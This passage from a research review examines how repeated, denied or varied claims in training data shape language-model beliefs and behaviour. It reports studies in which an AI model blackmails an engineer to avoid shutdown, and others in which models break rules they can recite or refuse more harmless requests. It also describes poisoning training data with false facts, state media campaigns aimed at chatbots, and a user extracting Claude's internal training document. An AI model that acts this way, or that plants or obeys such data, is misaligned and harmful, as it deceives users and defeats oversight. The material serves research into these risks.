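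To find out which part of the posts taught this, the researchers wrote passages that paired each number with each description of what police had done. Each combination produced 12 answers.

| Number in the passages | Description in the passages | Answers that report arson arrests | Answers that give 183 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Charges over alleged deliberate fires | 0 | 0 |
| 24 | Arrests for arson | 7 | 0 |
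| 183 | Charges over alleged deliberate fires | 0 | 5 |
| 183 | Arrests for arson | 8 | 5 |

The models learned the number and the story separately. A fact-checker who looked only at the number would miss the false story that the second group learned.

### Right answers and wrong decisions

Tian and Rizoiu used a guessing game to test the link between answers and decisions more precisely. They trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each chosen country. In the Qwen2.5 versions they describe in most detail, each statement was a separate training example of 8 to 20 tokens, written in one of five templates.

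In the game, a model answered seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether a country's capital was among four named cities. A fixed rule then picked whichever of eight cities best matched the answers. Models trained on false statements preferred the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time when the researchers compared it directly with the true one. But in the game, their answers led to the false capital in only 2.7% to 21.3% of rounds, versus 0.3% to 6.9% for models trained on true statements. The direct comparison therefore greatly overstated how often the false claim would determine a choice.

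A test that records only which answer is ahead could also understate the effect of the false statements, because it cannot detect a reduced lead. With 500 false statements per country, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. But those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 rounds in which the choice changed from the true capital to the false one. The false statements had reduced the true capital's advantage from a factor of about 100 million per token to about 1.16.

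Correcting a model's answers did not always correct its decisions. In one experiment, the researchers first trained a model on text in which false statements replaced all the true ones about certain capitals, then trained it on the true statements. The model then preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but it won only 10.8% of rounds, slightly below the 12.5% expected by chance. A model with the same corrective training but no earlier training on the false statements won 88.4%. In another experiment, where the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, the corrected model won 82.7%.

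Keeping true statements in the data may therefore limit the lasting damage. But the severe failure after correction was observed in one model with 1.5 billion weights, and the experiments used unusually large amounts of false text. With 1,000 statements per country, false text made up about 35% of the training tokens in the experiments with the two smallest models.

### Documents that deny the claim they repeat

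A debunking article has to state the false claim to reject it. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, found that fine-tuning on documents that flag a claim as false can make a model believe the claim. The effect appeared in every model they tested, including Kimi K2.5 and GPT-4.1. It also appeared when the documents labelled the claim as fiction. Penman confirmed this result in *Epistemic Goggles* (2026), using documents with labels at the beginning and end.

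*LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, a news report on the research, describes models trained on documents that denied that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres in 2024. The models still predicted that Sheeran would beat an amateur runner "by a massive margin". Neither repeating the denial many times nor attributing the claim to a debunked conspiracy website removed the belief. Naming the actual winner worked better, but the average belief rate across six claims was still 39.9%.

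Mayne and colleagues argue that training favors solutions in which the claim is true. A model can learn to include the negation, but further training tends to undo this. The structure of the documents may also contribute. If an article contains one warning that a story is false and then 20 sentences describing the story, most of its tokens train the model to continue the story. This cannot be the whole explanation, since repeating the denial also failed to keep models from believing the claim.

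The corrected bushfire posts had a better result, probably because they replaced the false account with the true one rather than repeating and denying it. Ordinary training should also be less vulnerable than the fine-tuning in these experiments, because it usually includes many pages that state the truth without mentioning the false claim. Still, it may be a mistake to count a debunking article as evidence against a claim if the article mostly describes the claim.

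### Belief without repeating the claim

A model can also act as if a claim were true without having trained on it. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (2026), Sutradhar and Roger fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts. Before each document, they placed the relevant fact in a marked section of the prompt. They then put a new false fact in that section and asked questions about it.

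A response counted as showing belief if it acted on the fact without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate of such responses was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on about 10,000. The fine-tuning data contained no copies of the new facts, but it repeated a pattern in which a document agrees with the fact stated before it.

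These beliefs were weaker than those implanted by training on documents about a single fact, and the models were more likely to abandon them when a user pushed back. The test facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which probably made the task easier. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for acting on the fact without mentioning the prompt. They warn that this makes the belief rate less reliable, because a model can learn to pass the test without believing the fact more deeply.

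### Separating copies, wording and rival claims

A claim that spreads online usually gains copies, new wordings and a larger share of the discussion at the same time. The table shows how far the main experiments separate these causes of belief.

| Experiment | Number of copies | Variety of wording | Share of rival claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill and colleagues | Tested by training longer on the same sentence | Varied | Not varied |
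| Lee, Huang and colleagues | Fewer copies of the original as variety increases | Varied | Not varied |
| *Believe It or Not* | Varied | Varied with the number of documents fixed | Not varied |
| Churina and colleagues | Changes with the share | Varied wording in all conditions | Varied |
| Tian and Rizoiu, capitals | Varied | Five templates in all conditions | Changes with the number of copies |

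Believe It or Not most clearly separates the effect of the number of statements from the effect of their variety. None of these experiments isolates the effect of the share of rival claims. In Layer of Truth, for example, raising the false share from 10% to 90% gives the model nine times as many false statements and one-ninth as many true ones. A better test would keep the number of false statements at 1,000 and combine them with 100, 1,000 or 10,000 true ones.

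None of these experiments varied how often a claim occurs within one document, either. The closest evidence comes from Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*. They had a language model rewrite each of 164,000 web pages up to 32 times, then trained a model with 300 million weights on the results. In one condition, the rewrites were separate documents in random order. In the other, all the rewrites of a page formed one long document, usually with the original at the end. The rewrites averaged 708 tokens and the training window was 4,096 tokens, so five or six rewrites could fit in one window.

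Joining the rewrites improved predictions of new web text as much as having 1.64 times the original amount of real data, compared with 1.48 times for separate rewrites. This may still be compatible with the finding that a model learns almost nothing from a paraphrase when the original statement comes just before it. Kim, Kotha and colleagues measured general prediction and benchmark scores, not recall of the facts in the pages. Training also included the original pages separately, so the model still had to predict them without the rewrites in view. Part of the gain came from being able to train for longer.

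Repeating a claim within a document may affect a model more directly when the document is in the prompt than when it is in the training data. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), Schuster, Gautam and Markert tested 13 open models on conflicting information. The models generally preferred claims from governments and newspapers to claims from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible claim could reverse this preference. A page that states a fake cure ten times in the same words may therefore do more harm when a search tool adds it to a model's prompt than when the model trains on it.

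## Propaganda and coordinated false stories in real training data

Governments and other organizations repeat chosen messages across the web. A state that controls its newspapers can have dozens of them print the same text on one day, and other websites then copy parts of it. This creates far more cross-document repeats than any experiment in which researchers plant a false claim in the training data and decide how often the model trains on it. But the effect of these repeats on a model is harder to measure because researchers don't control the copies.

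### Chinese state media in web data

*State media control influences large language models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues, published in *Nature* in May 2026, is the most thorough study of propaganda in real training data. They studied two collections of Chinese news, which they call state-coordinated media. One has about 530,000 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to scripts from the central government. The other has about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. The articles include condolences and interest rate announcements as well as praise for the Communist Party, and they are not necessarily false.

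The researchers compared these articles with 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training set made from web pages, by looking for shared runs of five words. If no run occurs twice in the same document, the score they used is

cos(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / √(|A| · |B|)

where A and B are the sets of runs in the two documents. They counted a score of at least 0.2 as a match, so two texts with 1,000 runs each would match if they shared 200. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs just above this cutoff. One judged that 86% showed copying, either from each other or from a shared source, and the other put the figure at 95%.

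About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. The rate was 3% to 24% for documents that mention political leaders or institutions, but close to the average for those that mention football or the weather.

In most matches, the web page shares some passages with a state article but also contains other material, so the repeated text is mainly passages that recur across documents. The match rate does not show how often any one passage occurs or whether it recurs within a page.

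Partial copying also explains why so much of this text remained in CulturaX after its makers removed duplicates. The two texts in the example above have a Jaccard index of 200/1,800, or about 0.11. MinHash with 14 bands of 8 numbers would match about one such pair in 3 million.

Waight and colleagues report that the matched documents outnumber those from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1. But they identified state media by its text and Wikipedia by its web address, so the Wikipedia count leaves out copies of its articles on other sites. When they searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way, the ratio was about 12 to 1.

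### What commercial models could recite

Companies rarely publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for signs of memorization. They chose 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguish state-coordinated media from other Chinese web text and gave each model the first ten words of each one. A completion counted as memorized if changing fewer than 40% of its characters would turn it into the real ending. By this loose standard, GPT and Claude models from 2024 or earlier completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. When the limit was 20% instead, the rates were about half as high.

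The models completed common phrases from the rest of CulturaX no more often than the state phrases, which is surprising because the common phrases were much more frequent. In a 5% sample of the Chinese documents, their opening words occurred a median of 3,469 times, compared with 89 for the state phrases. They should also have been easier to guess, since 44% of their openings had only one ending in the sample, compared with 6% for the state phrases.

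One possible reason is that the companies trained on different data. Many of the published examples of common phrases are website disclaimers, which a company might filter out. The result is good evidence that the models trained on state wording, but it gives little evidence of how many copies they needed.

A harder test used 6,499 articles based on scripts that at least 30 newspapers had printed on a single day. The researchers picked three consecutive sentences at random from each article and gave the models the first half of that passage. The five models produced only 50 close completions in total. Claude 3 Opus produced 26 of them, or 0.4% of the passages, though refusals may have lowered its figure.

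The completions were meant to show that the models had trained on whole articles and not only on official slogans, but some are weak evidence of this. Four models completed Xi's condolence message about a plane fire at a Moscow airport. Xi's message about an explosion in Beirut uses nearly the same sentences, so a model could have learned the standard wording without memorizing either article.

### Training a model on scripted news

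To test whether this text can change a model's answers, Waight and colleagues gave Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen little Chinese, further training on one of three sets of documents:

- scripted news articles
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
- general Chinese web pages of similar length, without any that closely resembled state-coordinated media

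They then trained every version to answer questions, using the same mostly English examples. They used GPT-4o to compare each version's answers to 144 Chinese-language questions about China with those of a base version that had no extra Chinese training. If the extra training had no effect, each version would give the more favourable answer about half the time.

After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time. The examples had at most 512 tokens each, or about 3.3 million in total. Training on other state news or on web pages also made the answers more favourable, but by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the base version and the version trained on web pages answered yes. The version trained on other state news answered that the system is a hybrid, and the version trained on scripted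 news answered that China is a democratic country.

The experiment shows that training on scripted news can change a model's answers, and can change them more than training on other news on similar topics. The size of the effect in ordinary training could be quite different. The model saw the scripted news at the end of its training, when text tends to have the most influence. The effect was also smaller when the question-answering examples were in Chinese. Repeating the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B led to the same conclusions.

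The experiment doesn't show that repetition caused the change, because the researchers did not vary the number of copies. Scripted articles differ from the other sets in what they claim and in their official style. They may also have contained more near-duplicates, in which case repetition could explain part of the difference. The researchers had removed duplicates, but the 6,499 widely printed articles came from this set and fell into only 1,788 groups of related texts.

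To isolate the effect of repetition, researchers could take 64 scripted articles, include each one 1, 10 or 100 times, and fill any remaining space in the dataset with neutral Chinese text. A run with 6,400 different scripted articles would show whether variety matters more than repetition. Rewriting the articles in everyday language would separate the effect of their claims from the effect of their style.

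Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it publishes a lot of text in a language few others write in and phrases its key ideas consistently. Consistent phrasing should help a model recite a slogan, but in the experiments on belief, models applied a claim more widely when the training documents varied. A state campaign can combine consistent phrasing with varied documents by placing the same slogans in thousands of different articles.

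### Asking the same question in two languages

If state media affects commercial models, its influence should be strongest in the language it uses. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English, then translated each pair of answers into one language to hide which was which. Nine research assistants judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

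With an AI model as the judge, the figures for questions about China were:

| Model | Chinese-language answer more favourable |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

The researchers found the same pattern with questions from real users that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party. They then tested models on 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its official language. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the country's government and leaders more favourably in the official language than in English.

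These comparisons can't separate the effects of repetition from those of censorship. A government that tells newspapers what to print usually also removes criticism, and either practice would make the published text more favourable to it. Chinese-language writing could also be more positive about China for reasons unrelated to the state, and companies may tune their models differently in different languages. Waight and colleagues accept that no single study settles the matter, but argue that state control of the media best explains their combined results.

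### State media from 136 countries

Researchers can also measure how much state media is in training data by counting pages from known outlets. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) used a database of outlets that governments own, run or heavily influence. They found the outlets' websites and extracted 118 million of their pages from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two public training sets.

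State media supplied 17.8% of all Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, 8.3% of Turkmen pages and 7.8% of Belarusian pages. These figures include every country's state media, some of which is editorially independent. Outlets that the researchers classify as controlled supplied 58.5% of the Uyghur state media pages, or about 10% of all Uyghur pages. The controlled category includes US-funded broadcasters such as Radio Free Asia, so not all of that 10% is Chinese propaganda.

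For Chinese, the share was only 0.2%, about one-eighth of the share that matched state-coordinated media in CulturaX. The ratio is rough because the two studies used different web data and definitions. But a count of pages from known outlets leaves out all copies on other websites.

The dataset also repeats many whole pages. FineWeb was deduplicated one crawl at a time, so an article that stayed online could enter the data again with each crawl. Removing duplicates across the whole dataset would leave 58 million articles, so each appears about twice on average.

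Among English state media pages, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li, Haider and colleagues attribute the steep rise after mid-2024 mainly to independent outlets blocking web crawlers. Claims from controlled outlets can therefore become more common relative to rival claims even if nobody publishes more propaganda. State media as a whole stayed between 0.2% and 0.6% of pages in the English data.

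One side of a dispute can publish far more articles than the other. The researchers compared about 216,000 English articles from controlled Russian outlets with about 4,000 from controlled Ukrainian ones. A Russian article said Crimea "rejoined Russia", while a Ukrainian one said Russia had annexed it.

State media can also influence an answer without being in the training data. In another experiment, Li, Haider and colleagues gave four models articles from state media and asked which country various disputed territories belong to. The articles made the models' English answers agree with Wikipedia less often in 8 of 16 setups and more often in 2. This matters for the best-known dispute about propaganda and chatbots, because most of the chatbots involved could search the web.

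### The Pravda network

Pravda is a network of about 150 pro-Russian websites. They mostly republish material from Russian state media, officials and influencers, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to an American Sunlight Project figure cited in Axios's *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Many of these articles must be copies or translations of text from other documents.

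NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on false stories from the network. The chatbots repeated the stories 33% of the time, according to Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*. They identified the stories as disinformation in 48.2% of cases and gave inconclusive answers in 18.2%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

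Sadeghi and Blachez describe the network as a deliberate attempt to influence AI. They quote John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who produces propaganda in Moscow, telling Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI." Researchers call this tactic LLM grooming. The term applies whether a false story enters a model's training data or turns up when a chatbot searches the web.

We can't distinguish between these routes from the audit, but some of its questions suggest that the models used search. One question was whether Donald Trump had ordered the closure of a US military facility in Greece. If that story dates from Trump's second term, it was less than seven weeks old when NewsGuard published its results, probably too recent to be in the models' training data.

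Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, ran their own test in April 2025 and found far fewer problems. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking each chatbot every question four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim, 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, and only four did both.

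All 34 citations appeared in answers to questions about obscure stories, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. Broad questions on topics that reputable media had covered, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine, produced none. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the main cause is a "data void", a topic on which a search finds few reliable sources.

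The two tests differ mainly in their questions. Alyukov and colleagues criticize NewsGuard for using obscure prompts and not publishing the full set. They also say the audit mixed up answers that repeated a false claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation, but the breakdown in The Decoder lists the two separately. Alyukov and colleagues' own study is small, and they could not rule out that the chatbots had made up some of the false answers.

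Data voids explain the citations better than they explain the false answers. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim but never cited a Pravda site. Its errors could have come from other web pages, its training data or guessing. The lack of citations is also only weak evidence against grooming through training data, because a model can answer from its weights without citing a source.

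The two explanations are also compatible. A network that publishes a story nobody else covers can fill a data void, whether or not it intends to. The same could happen in training data. If all 3.6 million articles entered a training set and averaged 1,000 tokens, they would make up only about 0.02% of a collection of 15 trillion tokens. But for an obscure claim, they might supply nearly every document on the subject, with no competing claim.

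A better test of grooming through training data would use models with public training sets and search turned off. Researchers could count how often each Pravda story occurs in the data, including edited copies and translations, and check whether the models are more likely to accept stories that occur more often. They would also need to account for how many documents contradict each story.

### Blocking websites and removing topics

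Excluding known propaganda sites from the training data is the simplest defence, but it misses text that other sites have copied. Only about 12% of the CulturaX documents that matched Chinese state-coordinated media came from known government or news sites. The sites with the most matches included those of a biotechnology company and a machinery manufacturer, and a fiction-reading site.

Blocking known government and news sites would also remove a lot of other text. These sites supplied 7.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, or about 14.5 million. Removing those documents would delete roughly 380,000 that matched and 14 million that did not, while leaving about 2.7 million matching documents in place. The list of sites was incomplete, so a longer one would catch more.

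Lists of blocked sites also go out of date. Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries* (2025) notes that the network keeps adding domains. The network's content can also spread through trusted sources. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports that Wikipedia contributors have regularly cited Pravda sites, which may let material from sanctioned Russian outlets bypass restrictions. A developer who blocked every Pravda site would still train on those Wikipedia articles.

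*TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 30 billion weights for 34 European languages. Its developers first blocked websites linked to Russian propaganda, but still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda and strongly anti-Western material in the remaining Russian text. They then used a program that groups documents by vocabulary to sort the Russian data into 200 topics, and deleted the topics whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

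Removing whole topics catches copies of the propaganda on any website, even reworded ones. But it also deletes accurate reporting on those topics, including Russian-language articles that contradict it. The model might then rely more on text in other languages, or have little information on these topics when someone asks in Russian. Bergmanis and colleagues compared TildeOpen with similar models on benchmarks of grammar, reading comprehension and exam knowledge, which would not reveal either effect.

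A narrower filter could compare each document with known propaganda, much as Waight and colleagues did. It would catch copied passages wherever they appear, but it would need a large collection of originals and would miss most translations. It would also flag articles that quote propaganda to refute it. Deleting those articles could remove useful corrections, though the experiments on negated claims suggest that an article that mostly repeats a false story may do little to correct it.

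## Repeated policy text: rules, disclaimers and warnings

AI developers sometimes train a model on repeated text about how an AI system should behave, hoping that the model will behave that way. Other policy text, such as disclaimers and safety warnings, recurs in training data because many pages contain it.

A model trained on a rule many times may learn to recite it, to say what it requires in a new case, or to follow it. Suppose the rule is that an assistant must not deceive users. A model might quote this rule exactly and explain that it forbids inventing a delivery date to calm a customer, but still invent a date when it handles a customer's complaint itself.

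### The document that Claude could recite

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025. A user, Richard Weiss, asked it for its system message, the instructions that a developer places before a conversation, and some replies contained a section called "soul_overview". Weiss regenerated one reply ten times, and the only difference was a missing parenthetical remark, according to an account quoted in Willison (2025), *Claude 4.5 Opus’ Soul Document*. He then had several instances of Claude reconstruct the text together, according to The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude’s character*. The result was about 14,000 tokens long and covered Claude's values, its priorities and things it must never do. Reddit users obtained matching snippets, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accidentally Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model’s ‘Soul’*.

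Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the text was based on a real document and wrote that "we did train Claude on it, including in SL" (supervised learning, in which a model trains on examples of the output its developers want). She said the recovered versions were not always accurate but most were "pretty faithful". In January 2026 Anthropic published the full document, now called a constitution, which has more than 35,000 tokens according to *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026). Because Anthropic had still been revising the document, the difference in length does not show how much Weiss missed.

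The ten repetitions tested only one reply, not all 14,000 tokens. They also measured consistency, and a model can make the same mistake every time, so Askell's confirmation is better evidence of accuracy. Claude Opus 4, released six months earlier, could not reproduce the text, which suggests that Anthropic added it to the training later. Reciting a text this long takes very strong memorization, because a model that got each token right 99.99% of the time would produce 14,000 tokens without an error in only about a quarter of attempts.

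The case does not show how many copies this took, because Askell gave no number and did not say whether Claude trained on the whole document repeatedly, on other texts that quote it, or on both. Later Anthropic research suggests that quotation could produce many copies. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) had Claude write blog posts, podcast transcripts and other documents about the constitution, and told it to quote the constitution directly where that made sense. One collection of such documents and stories exceeded 300 million tokens. If 1% of it consisted of quotations spread evenly over a 14,000-token document, a model would train on each passage about 200 times, even if no two documents were alike. The 1% is only an illustration, but a varied collection can contain many exact cross-document repeats.

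### Canary strings and boilerplate

BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, marks its files with a canary string, a notice containing a long random code. Developers can use the code to find the files and keep them out of training data. One user asked about the string in Meta's own app, which searched the web for the answer, and then switched to a site that appeared to have no search. There the user asked Llama 3.1 405B what a canary string is, then whether it knew about BIG-bench's, and finally for the code. The model gave the correct code.

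The code is random, so the model could not have guessed it or inferred it from the meaning of other text. This makes the case good evidence of verbatim memorization. It is weaker evidence that the model trained on the test questions, since web pages that discuss the canary string also print it. Nobody outside Meta knows how many copies the training data contained. Most were probably in separate files and followed the same introductory words, which would give the model a consistent cue for recalling the code.

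Terms of service and medical disclaimers also recur across many pages in fixed wording. Licences and similar boilerplate made up most of the longest passages that Barmina and colleagues' models reproduced without a prompt. But frequent repetition alone does not guarantee that a model will reproduce a text. In the study of Chinese state media, commercial models completed common web phrases, many of them website disclaimers, no more often than they completed much rarer state slogans.

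Models produce boilerplate of their own, such as the refusal phrase "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, searched answers for 48 such phrases. A second model then checked long answers that contained one, because an answer may open with a refusal phrase and then give the requested information.

### Warnings separated from their instructions

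Deduplication can remove a warning but keep the instructions it belongs to, as in the earlier example of the repair page, and this can happen across many sites. Suppose 1,000 websites each describe a different cleaning job and end with the same 60-token warning against mixing bleach with ammonia. MinHash would keep all the pages because most of their text differs. Penedo and colleagues' method would then delete all 1,000 warnings, since each is over its 50-token minimum, and keep the cleaning instructions. A program that kept one copy of the warning would still leave 999 pages without it.

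The program is more likely to remove a warning that has standard wording. If each site had written its own version, the program would keep most of them. Removal also depends on length. A single hazard statement on a chemical label, such as "Causes severe skin burns and eye damage", is far too short for the program to remove, but a fixed block of several statements could be long enough.

The model would probably still learn from other pages that the mixture is dangerous, but it might be less likely to include a warning when it gives cleaning instructions, because most of the instructions it trained on would lack one. The deduplication experiments described earlier would not reveal this change because they measured recitation, loss and benchmark scores. Researchers could test for it by training one model on manuals with their warnings and another on the same manuals without them, then counting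 how often each model adds a warning to new instructions.

The later warnings on the repair page should do little to help the model memorize the wording, but they could still teach it that a warning belongs after each procedure. A filter that keeps only one warning per page would remove that pattern.

### Copying a description or rewording it

The most direct comparison of exact repeats with restatements for text about AI behaviour is in *Taken out of context*, by Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023). They invented seven chatbots and described each in a sentence. One, Pangolin, answers every question in German. They fine-tuned GPT-3 (175 billion weights) on 300 copies of each description, each copy in a separate document. They then told the model which chatbot it was and asked it a question, without mentioning the chatbot's task.

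The model performed the right task at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before training, and the researchers attribute the difference to noise in the grading. Training for five epochs worked no better than training for one. When they replaced the copies with 300 rewordings of each description, accuracy rose to 17%. Another test varied the share of rewordings while keeping the number of training examples fixed. Accuracy was about 0% with exact copies alone and clearly exceeded the untrained model's once a tenth of the descriptions were rewordings.

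The models recalled a description more easily than they acted on it. After training on enough reworded text, even the smallest models could state a chatbot's task when asked new questions, but they improved much less at performing it. Larger models did better at both.

These results fit O'Neill and colleagues' finding that training a model repeatedly on one sentence teaches it to state the sentence better than to use it. But GPT-3 is far weaker than current models, and an accuracy of 17% is still low. Some failures may also have had nothing to do with rules. For example, one chatbot had to give a country's calling code, which the model may not have known.

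### Varied documents about how an AI should behave

Newer studies mostly start from varied text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. In one version, about 1% of the text described AI systems making good choices in high-stakes situations. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write test questions, each with a safe option and a harmful one. For 2,671 of the questions, they had other models generate about 2,800 documents per question. The documents included news articles, lectures and science fiction in which an AI faced a similar situation and took the safe option.

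| Added documents | Harmful choices, questions with matching documents | Harmful choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| AI systems behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| AI systems behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The improvement on questions without matching documents suggests that the model learned more than a list of answers. The improvement also persisted after further training as an assistant. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples made 9% harmful choices, compared with 34% for the model without added documents. Adding about a tenth as much of this text at the very end of base training gave 15.2% harmful choices after assistant training, close to the 13.2% from adding it throughout.

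The main experiments varied what the documents described, not how often the model trained on the same document. Every extra statement was a new text, so the results cannot show whether 2,800 copies of one good story would have worked as well. The model also chose between two written options, which is closer to saying what a rule requires than to following it during a task.

Kutasov and colleagues measured something closer to whether a model follows policy text. They put Claude in a fictional office where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about well-behaved AI systems, lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Larger collections helped more, up to 350 million tokens, but they contained more documents, not simply more copies of the same ones.

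The researchers worried that a model might memorize the constitution without acting on it. They found that models with better factual knowledge of it also answered open-ended questions more in line with it and blackmailed less often, which they take as evidence that the models had partly internalized it. However, the models also differed in how much text they had trained on, which could have improved all three scores independently. Other results show a remaining gap between knowing the document and internalizing it. Models, including Opus 4.5, answered differently when asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, improved factual recall but not the open-ended scores.

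Repeating the right action in many similar scenarios did little by itself. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to do something unethical, which reduced harmful behaviour across three tests only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values. A much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, produced the same improvement.

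Training on any large set of well-written documents might change a model's behaviour, whatever rules the documents contain. To control for this, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, generated about 18,000 documents from Claude's constitution and a similar set from a handbook on careful work that contains nothing about values. On each set they trained an adapter, a small group of extra weights, for a model with about 4 billion weights.

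The constitution adapter raised the share of multi-turn attacks that the model resisted by about 15 percentage points. Subtracting the handbook adapter from it, to remove effects common to both, doubled the gain to about 30 points. The handbook adapter made the model less safe against simpler attacks, so the content of the rules mattered. The combined adapter also increased refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 points.

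Lowet and Kurzeja also put a summary of the constitution in the prompt. This worked well against short attacks, but stopped helping when they inserted long stretches of unrelated text between the summary and the attack. The adapters still worked in that case. A rule stored in the weights can therefore be more dependable than one in the prompt, but the experiment does not show how many repetitions are needed to store it.

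In all of these comparisons, the researchers spread their restatements of a rule over separate documents or conversations, so none of them tests what happens when one document states a rule several times.

### Models that know a rule and break it

The clearest separation between knowing rules and following them comes from Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a job in which a model assigns ships to trade routes under a charter of seven rules, which sometimes requires it to choose a more expensive crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens of varied documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and saving money led to the same choice.

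When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones in which the dispatcher broke the charter to save money, and repeated the fine-tuning. The resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, the two versions were about equally good at stating the rules and equally likely to say they preferred rules to profit.

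The 2% figure makes the model seem more fragile than it was, because the other 98% of the examples fitted either motive and only these 164 showed which to follow. Even so, the earlier documents contained thousands of times more text, and increasing them to as much as a billion tokens did not prevent the reversal. In a related reinforcement learning experiment, another model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its written reasoning before choosing the cheaper crew.

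Rules that appeared only in the documents also had a weaker effect than rules that the fine-tuning examples demonstrated. Baines and colleagues left two of the seven rules out of the fine-tuning examples and made every example follow the charter. GLM-4.5-Air followed these two rules 53% of the time after training on the charter documents and 19% after training on unrelated text. The improvement shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' examples of the two rules in action with general descriptions of the same length. More text about a rule may therefore help less than text that shows someone applying it.

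Ordinary models also fail to follow the rules they state. Mittal prompted four models to state their safety rules in 45 categories and then tested them with harmful requests. Llama 3.3 70B's stated rule was to always refuse in 80% of the categories, but only 21% of its responses in those categories matched that rule. The match was 78% for o4-mini, a reasoning model, though it gave no clear rule for 29% of the categories.

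These figures depend heavily on wording. Most of the requests were altered versions of a smaller set, and Llama refused 56% of the originals but only 19% of the altered ones. The test counted a substantial answer as compliance if it contained none of the 48 refusal phrases, so it could have missed unusual refusals. DeepSeek-V3.1 was both a tested model and the judge. The study does not trace the stated rules to training text, so it cannot show whether repetition caused the mismatch.

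A model can also follow a policy that it cannot describe. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, trained Qwen3-32B on invented business policies. They first used paraphrases, question-answer pairs and simulated cases, then added between 1,000 and 30,000 worked task examples. The table shows the results for a complex policy when the prompt did not include the policy text.

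| Worked examples | Score on questions about the policy | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.59 | 16% |
| 5,000 | 0.31 | 27% |
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 39% |
| 20,000 | 0.20 | 41% |
| 30,000 | 0.13 | 47% |

As the model got better at following the policy, it got worse at answering questions about it. A version trained only on worked examples scored zero on the questions but completed up to 36% of the tasks. Liu and colleagues suggest that worked examples teach a model to solve particular tasks rather than to understand the rules. When a prompt replaced the policy with a new one, the trained models completed at most 8% of tasks, compared with 53% for the original model with a policy in its prompt. Each result comes from a single run, but the trend is large enough to matter for testing, because a developer who judged these models by their answers about the policy would pick the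 one that followed it least.
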